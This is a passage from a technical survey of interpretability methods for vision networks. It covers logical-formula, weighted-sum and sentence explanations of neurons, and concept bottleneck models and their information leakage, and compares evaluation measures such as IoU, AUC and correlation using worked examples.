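| Score | 1.0 for "crossing" | A lower score on new photographs | Everything except crossings |
| Sentence | "black and white stripes" | Stripes that don't activate it, if people agree on what counts as stripes | How strongly it responds to what |

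The score compares every photograph that shows a crossing with every photograph that doesn't, and is the fraction of these pairs in which the photograph with the crossing has the higher value. Here it always does, so "crossing" gets a perfect score even though the neuron also fires on 20 photographs without a crossing.

Suppose a new photograph shows piano keys. The formula predicts that the neuron fires, and the sum predicts a value of about 1. The score for "crossing" is little help in predicting the response. Only the sentence would also have predicted the response to striped shirts, because its author didn't have to choose from the list.

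One piano that doesn't activate the neuron would refute a strict logical rule, but nobody discards a compositional explanation over one exception. Counted in whole photographs, "crossing OR piano" has an IoU of 20/30, or 0.67, and real formulas often score below 0.1. The search establishes only that a formula fits better than the others tested, so the formula is a best fit, like the weighted sum.

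### Adding concepts up

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue for explaining a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts because its weaker responses matter too. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each of the 50,000 test photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth of photographs accounted for 31 per cent. On average, each of the top 100 had seven or eight times the effect of a photograph chosen at random, but they made up only 0.2 per cent of the test data.

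Their method works like this:

1. For every photograph and every concept, estimate the probability that the concept is present. The estimates come from human labels or from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP.
2. Reduce the neuron's activation map for each photograph to its mean.
3. Find the weights w that minimise ‖wᵀP − q‖² + λR(w). Here P is the table of probabilities, q is the list of the neuron's values, and R is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
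4. Build the final sum from the concepts with the largest weights, one at a time. Add a concept only if it raises the correlation with the neuron's values on held-out photographs by more than 0.02, and stop at ten. Then fit the weights again without the penalty.

For the last layer of ResNet-50, the sums contain between four and five concepts on average. The sum for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The neuron also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which methods that use only the photographs with the highest values had missed. On new photographs, the values that Oikarinen and Weng predicted from the SigLIP sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' actual values, twice the 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels.

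Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums to formulas because a sum needs no cut-off between firing and not firing and takes only about four seconds per neuron to find. They also object that the 15 concepts of a clustered explanation interact in complicated ways. But they compared their sums with single labels and captions, not with formulas, so their experiments don't show whether sums are better than formulas.

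Unlike formulas, sums can't express AND. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 for red cars and 0 for everything else, and that red cars, other cars, other red things and everything else are equally common. The best-fitting sum is 0.5 × red + 0.5 × car − 0.25. It predicts 0.75 for a red car and 0.25 for a green car or a red apple, while the formula "red AND car" gives the correct values of 1 and 0.

Like CLIP-Dissect, the method discards location in step two. Oikarinen and Weng note that it could also run on labelled pixels, but this would take more resources.

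### Writing a sentence

Lee and colleagues describe sentences as an intuitive extension of formulas. Sentences can describe where things are relative to each other. For example, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on other grass. The formula "grass AND animal" wouldn't describe this neuron, because a pixel that shows grass doesn't show an animal. La Rosa and Gilpin mention that some researchers have added relative position to formulas, but the usual three operators (AND, OR and NOT) can't express "near".

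The method of Hernandez and colleagues, called MILAN, starts with the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. It then looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information:

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here E stands for the marked pictures. The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe the marked regions as d, which a captioning model estimates. The second measures how likely people are to use d for any neuron, which a language model estimates. Hernandez and colleagues trained both models on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons. *CoSy* (2024) describes the need for such a dataset as the method's main limitation, because the models may not work well on other tasks.

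Like CLIP-Dissect's score, this penalises vague descriptions. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05 for "animals", and 0.04 and 0.001 for "grass near animals". The ratios are 2 and 40, so the more specific description scores much higher.

In practice, the full penalty produces awkward sentences because it also penalizes common words such as "the", so Hernandez and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.2. With the same invented numbers, "animals" would then be chosen, scoring −1.70 against −1.84. This setting therefore partly determines how vague the sentences are.

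One advantage of sentences is that people can search them. Hernandez and colleagues trained a network on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. On test photographs with random names, its accuracy was 58.8 per cent. They searched MILAN's descriptions of 1,024 neurons for "text", "word" and "letter", and 300 neurons matched. Switching off 13 of these raised the accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

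They had chosen the 13 by switching off neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary photographs. The same procedure without the descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions did help find neurons that were causing errors. The 4.9-point gain is slightly inflated, though, because the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop. When they decided without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

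### A formula scored by statistics

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that produces formulas with AND, OR and NOT. It finds them by beam search, as Mu and Andreas did, but doesn't measure spatial alignment. Each concept is a yes-or-no label for a whole picture, so the method needs no masks. It usually averages a neuron's activation map into a single number.

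The score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC:

AUC = (pairs in which the picture with the concept has the higher value) / (all pairs)

Each pair has one picture with the concept and one without. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. The AUC is the score in the third row of the table above.

The AUC tends to favour narrow labels. In the stripes example, "crossing" scores 1.0 and "crossing OR piano" scores 0.94, although the broader formula describes more of what the neuron does. The formula gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a matching and a non-matching image. The matching image ranks higher in 1,500 of them, and pianos tie with shirts in the other 100, so the AUC is 1,500/1,600 ≈ 0.94.

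To deal with this, Bykov and colleagues can require a formula to be true of some minimum share of the pictures. For neuron 88 of a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Formula | Share of pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

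All three could describe the same neuron. Which one the user sees depends on how general the user wants the answer to be.

The AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, so unlike IoU, it comes with a significance test. The test measures how likely a difference at least as large between the neuron's activations on pictures with and without the concept would be if the neuron ignored the concept. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels found by INVERT had p-values below 0.005.

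A statistically significant result is easier to get when a search has already picked the best label. Bykov and colleagues use 1,473 basic concepts. If a neuron's values were random, about 74 of these concepts would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, even before the search combined them into formulas.

A label can also be statistically significant without being the best description of a neuron. Bykov and colleagues' method labelled one neuron "African chameleon", and this label passed the significance test. They then added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, and the method changed the label to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The test had shown only that the neuron's values were different for chameleons than for other pictures.

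INVERT also shows that explanations of the same form can have different goals. Its formulas look just like those of compositional explanations, but they describe which pictures activate a neuron, while compositional explanations describe where in a picture the neuron fires.

### Testing the labels on new pictures

One way to avoid testing a label on the data that produced it is to collect new pictures. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, studying a layer of 64 neurons near the output of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene.

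For each neuron, the researchers collected positive examples, photographs that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and negative examples, which activated it to at most 20 per cent. Each photograph came with a list of the objects in it, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A concept-induction program then searched for a logical expression that was true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. Some results are single classes, such as "skyscraper", and others are conjunctions, such as "footboard AND chain".

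The program rates an expression by its coverage, the share of all examples that the expression sorts correctly. Fourteen neurons never fired, and the labels for the other 50 all had coverage above 0.96, which looks excellent.

Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the new pictures through the network. They used a Mann–Whitney test to check whether pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron more than other pictures did. They count 20 of the 50 labels as confirmed. For each of these, more than 80 per cent of the new pictures of the concept activated the neuron.

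| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Pictures of the concept that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 48 | road | 0.984 | 100% | 73.9% |
| 60 | paper towels AND jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1.2% |

Neuron 60 has nearly perfect coverage, yet none of the new pictures activated it. A likely reason is that coverage counts positive and negative examples together. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that is never true would still have a coverage of 0.99.

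The label "road" for neuron 48 passed, but it is much less informative than "crosswalk" for neuron 1. Even if half of all pictures showed a road, only about 57 per cent of the pictures that activated neuron 48 would show one. If half showed a crosswalk, the figure for neuron 1 would be about 75 per cent. Dalal and colleagues argue that most work on neuron labels neglects such false alarms. They add an error margin to each label, so the explanation combines a logical expression with a statistic that shows how far a user can rely on it.

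### Reading more into a description than the data support

La Rosa and Gilpin give an example of two formulas with the same IoU that are easy to read differently. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". Their optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". From the first formula, a reader might conclude that the neuron responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. But the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms:

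| Case | In the dataset? | Beam search formula | Optimal search formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball pit outside a dining room | Yes | True | True |
| Flower outside a dining room | Yes | True | True |
| Flower in a dining room | Yes | False | False |
| Ball pit in a dining room | No | False | True |

The formulas disagree only about the last case, which never occurs, so they get the same score. La Rosa and Gilpin call the second formula the correct one. It is less misleading because it applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can test it. Taken literally, though, it predicts that the neuron would fire for a ball pit in a dining room, and the data don't support that either. To test that prediction, someone would have to make such a picture and run it through the network.

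AND NOT can also mislead when one concept covers a whole picture and the other only part of it. Another neuron got the formula "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent". "Pasture" is a scene label, so its mask includes any sky in the picture. "Pasture AND NOT sky" therefore means the parts of pasture pictures that aren't sky, not pastures photographed without any sky. Beam search found "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky", with the same reported IoU of 0.0611. A pixel that shows a tent normally doesn't show sky, so "NOT sky" excludes few if any tent pixels, although a reader might take the formula to mean tents indoors.

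Weighted sums become ambiguous when two concepts nearly always occur together, unlike formulas, which become ambiguous when two concepts never do. Suppose the labels "crustacean" and "seafood" always appear on the same photographs. Then 4 × crustacean, 4 × seafood and 2 × crustacean + 2 × seafood all make the same predictions. Oikarinen and Weng's last step would keep only one of the two concepts, since the second adds nothing to the predictions, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the neuron ignores the other.

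Something similar may have happened with a real neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng explained as a weighted sum of concepts. When they used human labels, the largest term was 2.45 × decapod crustacean. When they used SigLIP instead, the sum began with 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean. The two versions used different concept lists and different estimates of what each photograph shows, so correlation between the concepts is only part of the reason the sums differ. The weights depend on these choices as well as on the neuron.

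The main danger with sentences is vagueness. People described one neuron as responding to sea life, but MILAN's description was "similar color patterns", which fits so many sets of pictures that it is hard to say what would refute it. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. People described a third neuron as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN's description was "noodle dishes". That description is clearly wrong, and a few pictures of brass instruments would be enough to show it.

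## Are the concepts found after training or built into the model?

Most of the methods described so far explain a network trained without any concepts in mind. If such a network does not clearly represent "crossing", even the best label for its neurons will be a weak match. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead learns a list of named concepts during training and computes its answer from them.

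### How a bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts. One part, g, turns a picture into a value for each concept on a fixed list. The other part, f, computes the answer from those values and has no other access to the picture:

picture → g → concept values → f → answer

To convert an ordinary network, they give one of its layers exactly as many neurons as there are concepts, and train each neuron to match its concept's label. They compare three ways of training:

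- *Independent*: g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two parts work together only once the model is in use.
- *Sequential*: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- *Joint*: both learn at once, by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). With λ = 0, this is an ordinary network.

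Suppose a model has to choose between "street" and "car park" using three concepts, and f is a single linear layer, which adds up the concept values with these weights:

| | Crossing | Car | Parking bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The photograph shows a car at a crossing with worn paint. The values from g are 0.1 for "crossing", 0.9 for "car" and 0.4 for "parking bay". "Street" scores 3 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2 and "car park" scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.7, so the answer is "car park". A person who notices the crossing can set its value to 1, which raises the score for "street" to 3.9 and changes the answer to "street".

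The same sums explain the original mistake. The car counted equally for both answers, so the decision depended on comparing 0.8 for parking bays with 0.3 for the crossing. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. They stress that it changes a value inside the model and doesn't show what would happen if the real world changed.

### What building the concepts in gains and costs

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis on 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs. The other was to name the species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

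| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the x-rays, but it made the bird models less accurate. Joint training recovered most of the loss.

Corrections helped in both tasks. Supplying the true values for two of the ten findings lowered the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated, with the dataset's own labels in place of an expert. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues had also given every member of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. They call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species vary.

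The independent models gained most from corrections, because their f had learned from true values. Corrections to the x-ray models helped less with the linear final layer of the worked example than with a small network in its place. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this. Perhaps the arthritis grade isn't a weighted sum of the findings, so a linear layer can't make full use of correct values. If so, the final layer that is easiest to read isn't always the one that gains most from corrections.

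Bottleneck models can also be more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck model. Many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

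The main drawback is the need for concept labels, although the labels can partly offset this by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. The other drawback is that someone has to train a new model, which doesn't help a person who wants to understand an existing one.

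### When a concept value carries more than the concept

Although the final layer receives only the concept values, someone who reads those values may not know everything the answer is based on. A value such as 0.7 can carry information unrelated to its concept, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose half of the photographs show streets, half show car parks, and all of them contain a car. The true label for "car" is always 1, so it can't help tell the scenes apart. A jointly trained model might still output 0.9 for cars in streets and 0.7 for cars in car parks. Both values round to 1, so its concept accuracy is perfect, but f can separate the scenes with a cut-off at 0.8. A person who sees the 0.7 and truthfully corrects it to 1 changes the answer from "car park", which is correct, to "street".

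Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with what they call the concepts-task leakage score:

leakage of a concept = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted value of the concept, c the true value and y the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer. In the car example, knowing the true value removes none of that uncertainty and knowing the predicted value removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second score measures the extra information that one concept's value carries about the other concepts.

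A model can have this problem and still predict accurately. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 stayed accurate, but the other model's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of a final layer trained on true concepts.

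Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score is therefore a useful but imperfect warning. It also has to be estimated from samples, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of a related measure depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

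The experiments also point to causes:

- A small λ leaves the concept values free to drift towards the answer. Raising λ reduces leakage, but not to zero.
- Continuous values have more room for hidden information than yes-or-no labels. Unbounded scores leak more than probabilities.
- Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.
- A linear final layer increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons when the answer wasn't a linear function of the concepts.

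The last cause is awkward because people choose linear layers to make the model easy to read. If the true rule is more complicated than a weighted sum, training can encode the extra complexity in the concept values, where nobody sees it.

Leakage can occur even in concepts irrelevant to the task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". This 2025 paper measures leakage by checking how much better the answer can be inferred from the predicted concepts than from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer.

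### Can the leak be stopped?

The surest fix is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and train the two parts independently. In the car example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the difference between the scenes disappears. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero for such "hard" models. Sinha and Zhang (2025) state in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that hard values leak more than continuous ones, but this doesn't fit those measurements. Rounding might fail if the two parts train together, because g could then learn to make mistakes that reveal the answer.

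Hard models lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts and trained a final layer on the true values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 84 per cent for birds, and by about as much for skin lesions. A model without leakage could not do much better with the remaining concepts.

Concept embedding models avoid this loss by replacing each concept's single value with a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The final layer receives a mixture of the two. These vectors can carry much more information than the concept itself, and the models use that extra capacity. Parisini and colleagues recount that removing up to 90 per cent of the bird attributes barely changed these models' accuracy, which suggests that their predictions depend mostly on information other than those attributes.

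*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such leakage is often desirable. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will fail unless it gets the information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly to corrections, and proposes ensuring this by training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

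This is a good argument if the main aim is an accurate model that experts can correct, but it is a weaker defence of the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. However, a hard model's answers follow entirely from the concept values it displays. Those values leave unexplained only why the answers are sometimes wrong.

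A good response to corrections may not show that a model relies on its concepts either. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models trained with corrections can store more information about the answer in the vector that a truthful correction selects. Correcting a concept then improves the answer even if the concept itself contributes little. They saw this in two of the five datasets they tested.

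Another approach is to give the extra information an explicit side channel, which runs from the picture to the answer and bypasses the concepts. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already noted, is that the side channel may still carry its own information about the crossing after someone corrects the concept "crossing". In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) restrict the side channel during training and let an expert decide which concepts may influence which answers. In a model that sorts clothing, for example, the answer "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops".

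They report that their models can avoid leakage and match ordinary networks when concepts are missing. However, they define leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, and they exclude anything that comes through a side channel. A user of the full model may know how much the side channel contributes, but not what it contains.

A model can also score low on leakage because its answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, a concept embedding model 0.098, and an energy-based design only 0.002. The energy-based design scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

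*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that correcting one concept leaves related ones unchanged. In the worked example, "parking bay" stayed at 0.4 after the person confirmed the crossing. The paper's add-on learns how the concept scores vary together. If the score for "parking bay" typically falls by half a point when "crossing" rises by one, a correction that raises "crossing" by two lowers "parking bay" by one.

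On the bird photographs, accuracy without corrections rose from 67.4 to 68.4 per cent, and the models improved faster as corrections came in. Training the add-on took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the CBM. The test covered only this dataset.

### Fitting a bottleneck onto a trained network

Two kinds of model fall between built-in concepts and explanations added afterwards. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced post-hoc CBMs in 2023, and Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free CBMs in the same year. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat both as versions of one procedure:

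1. Take a trained network, remove its final layer and freeze the rest.
2. Learn to compute a score for each concept from the remaining activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learn from a separate labelled collection such as Broden, or use an image-text model's vector for the concept's name. Oikarinen and colleagues have a language model write the concept list and CLIP label the training pictures.
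3. Train a new final layer that computes the answer from the concept scores.

This method doesn't require concept labels for the training pictures or a full retraining. But it replaces the final layer, so the result is a new predictor. If the two models give different answers for a photograph, an explanation of the new model's answer can't explain the old model's. Even if the answers match, the old final layer may have relied on something else in the activations.

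Researchers usually judge these models by the accuracy of their answers. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how little that proves by replacing the concepts with random directions. Suppose a network's activations for a picture are two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores

s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b

A new final layer can recover the original activations exactly, since a = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and b = (3s₁ − s₂)/7, and then compute whatever the old final layer did. The same holds for larger networks if there are enough random directions. Fewer are needed if the activations occupy only a small part of the activation space.

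On CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concept lists were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

To test the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of a single object, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They compared the trained final layer with one that follows the correct rule, such as classifying an object as a red striped square when "red", "striped" and "square" are all present. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work as well as the trained layer.

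| Source of the concepts | Concepts right | Answers right, trained layer | Answers right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

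The trained layer almost always predicts the right class, regardless of the quality of the concepts. With Grounding DINO, the correct rule does little better than guessing among the 36 classes, although 85 per cent of the concept predictions are right. A model can get most concepts right by usually predicting "absent", and the detector seldom recognised these concepts when they were present.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores faithful if they match the true concepts. A model that fails this test can still compute its answer from the scores it displays, but the concept names attached to those scores are wrong. The test results may also be worse than they would be for ordinary photographs, because the labelling models learned from natural images and the test used geometric shapes on a white background.

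The third row shows that wrong labels aren't always harmful, because random errors largely cancel out during training. But if a labelling model systematically marks "boat" wherever there is water, the concept "boat" will come to include water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations, which requires some true labels.

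When the concepts come from a separate collection of pictures, a simpler check is to train a classifier to tell that collection from the task's own pictures by their activations. The easier they are to tell apart, the less the concepts can be trusted. This measure needs no concept labels for the task, and in the artificial data it had a correlation of over 0.9 with the actual errors.

Papers on newer designs still compare them largely on accuracy. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". The model reached 72.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 69.5 per cent for a label-free CBM on the same network. The paper also reports accuracy when only a few concepts may be active, a more demanding test because the original activations are harder to reconstruct from a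 handful of scores.

### Logical formulas and language models

The final step of a CBM is usually a weighted sum or a small network, but it can also be a logical formula. Logic Explained Networks, which Ciravegna and colleagues developed, take concept values as input and learn to use only a few of them for each answer. To extract a formula, one rounds the values to true or false, notes which combinations lead to an answer, and joins these with OR. The formula might be "street if (crossing AND NOT parking bay) OR (traffic light AND NOT parking bay)".

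This formula describes the model's answer, whereas a compositional explanation describes a single neuron. Because of the rounding, the formula's result can differ from the network's answer in borderline cases. Researchers can train such a network to solve the task itself or to imitate an existing model, so the method can provide either a built-in explanation or one added afterwards.

For language models, an incomplete concept list is almost unavoidable, since no short list can determine the next word of an arbitrary text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes both text classifiers and text generators. The classifiers follow the label-free recipe, with automatically generated concepts and labels. The generators have a layer of named concept neurons alongside unnamed neurons, and training discourages the unnamed ones from carrying the named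 concepts. Users can steer the text by raising the activation of a concept neuron. But the unnamed neurons also affect the output, so the named concepts account for only part of each word choice.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from their ordinary bird network by training a linear classifier for each attribute on the network's activations. These classifiers were wrong about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues take this as a reason to build the concepts in when experts already know which ones they want.

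That is sensible advice for someone about to train a model. For someone who needs to find out what the ordinary network learned, the 9 per cent is useful because it shows that the network represents these attributes less clearly than one might hope, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read. A bottleneck model would have better concepts, but they wouldn't explain the ordinary network. A hospital commissioning a new x-ray system can ask for a bottleneck model, but if it wants to know why its current system fails on some patients, it needs an explanation of that system.

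A concept built into a model still needs to be examined after training. Sinha and Zhang describe experiments in which researchers covered the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the CBM still predicted the concept. A neuron trained to detect crossings may respond partly to the traffic lights that usually stand beside them. Researchers could test for this by erasing the crossing, as in the boat example, or by computing compositional explanations for the convolutional layers that feed the bottleneck.

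## Can explanations from different families be scored by the same test?

A formula, a weighted sum and a sentence each imply a prediction about which inputs make a neuron fire, as in the earlier example of the neuron for stripes. All three can therefore be scored by checking these predictions against the neuron's actual values. For a sentence, a person or another model first has to judge which pictures fit it.

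### Two labels for one neuron

Suppose two methods propose labels for the same neuron, and someone tests both on six photographs. The first two show cats and the next two show dogs.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Cat or dog" predicts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cat" predicts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

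If the neuron counts as firing when its value is above 0.5, it fires on the first three photographs. IoU computed over whole photographs is 3/4 = 0.75 for "cat or dog" and 2/3 = 0.67 for "cat", so the broader label scores higher. But "cat" has the higher correlation with the neuron's values, at 0.79 compared with 0.73 for "cat or dog".

The labels differ only on the two dogs. IoU counts the dog at 0.7 as a full hit, the same as the cat at 0.9. Correlation depends on how far each value lies from the neuron's average, which is 0.43. The first dog is 0.27 above it and the second is 0.33 below it, so including both dogs loses slightly more than it gains. If the first dog's value had been above 0.8, "cat or dog" would have scored higher on correlation too. The IoU ranking is just as easy to reverse. With the cut-off at 0.75, "cat" scores 1 and "cat or dog" only 0.5.

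### Which measures notice a bad label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes 19 existing evaluation methods as comparisons between two lists, one with the neuron's values and one showing where the concept is present. The methods differ in the measure they use to compare the lists, the source of the second list (labels, human raters or a model), what counts as one input (a picture, a pixel or a token) and the dataset.

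They then test 18 measures with two sanity checks:

- *Missing labels*: delete a random half of the places where the concept is marked as present. The label is now too narrow, so its score should fall.
- *Extra labels*: mark the concept as present in random other places until there are twice as many marks. The label is now too broad, so its score should fall again.

Oikarinen and colleagues pass a measure if its score drops noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both checks. They require this for real neurons and for idealised ones that match their concept perfectly.

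Most measures fail these seemingly easy tests, usually because of rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on all 10 photographs of crossings in a set of 100,000, and on no others. If someone wrongly labels 10 more photographs as crossings, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which neuron and label agree, falls only to 0.9999, because nearly all the photographs show no crossing and don't make the neuron fire.

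The results of the checks are in the last column below, next to scores worked out for the six photographs:

| Measure | "Cat or dog" | "Cat" | Passes both checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of firing photographs that fit the label | 1.00 | 0.67 | No, favours broad labels |
| Precision: share of the label's photographs that fire | 0.75 | 1.00 | No, favours narrow labels |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 0.94 | 1.00 | No, favours narrow labels |
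| IoU | 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.86 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.73 | 0.79 | Yes |
| AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve | 0.75 | 0.83 | Yes |

This matters for several results in earlier sections. Bau and colleagues' raters saw only the patches that activated a neuron most, so their ratings roughly measure recall, and they could accept a label such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. What Makinwa and colleagues call detection accuracy is precision, and what Dalal and colleagues call coverage is accuracy, which fails both checks.

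Recall is popular partly because raters need to judge only the pictures on which the neuron fires, while IoU and correlation also need judgements on all the others. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a measure that passes.

The checks don't settle the choice between "cat or dog" and "cat", because three of the five measures that pass score the first label higher and two score the second higher. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and they ran a second experiment on neurons whose concept is known, mostly in final layers. A good measure should score each neuron's true label above all the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67.

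That is a modest argument for correlation, but a final-layer neuron usually stands for one class, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may be systematically different. So the experiment is weak evidence about neurons whose explanation requires a formula such as "crossing OR piano". For those, IoU seems reasonable for testing what makes the neuron fire at all, and correlation for testing how strongly it fires.

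### Whole pictures or places within them?

The choice of input can matter as much as the choice of measure. In the earlier example with four photographs, a neuron fired on water in the left half while a boat was in the right half. Here is how "boat" scores as its label:

| | Counted in whole photographs | Counted in halves |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | −0.33 |

Correlation computed over the halves of each photograph shows that the boat is in the wrong place, but IoU computed over whole photographs does not. So testing location requires knowing where the concept is, but it doesn't require IoU.

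Location can be tested even in a family that wasn't designed to locate concepts. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, did this with post-hoc concept bottleneck models in which each concept has a vector with one weight per neuron. They multiplied each neuron's activation map by its weight and averaged the results to map where the concept is supposed to be.

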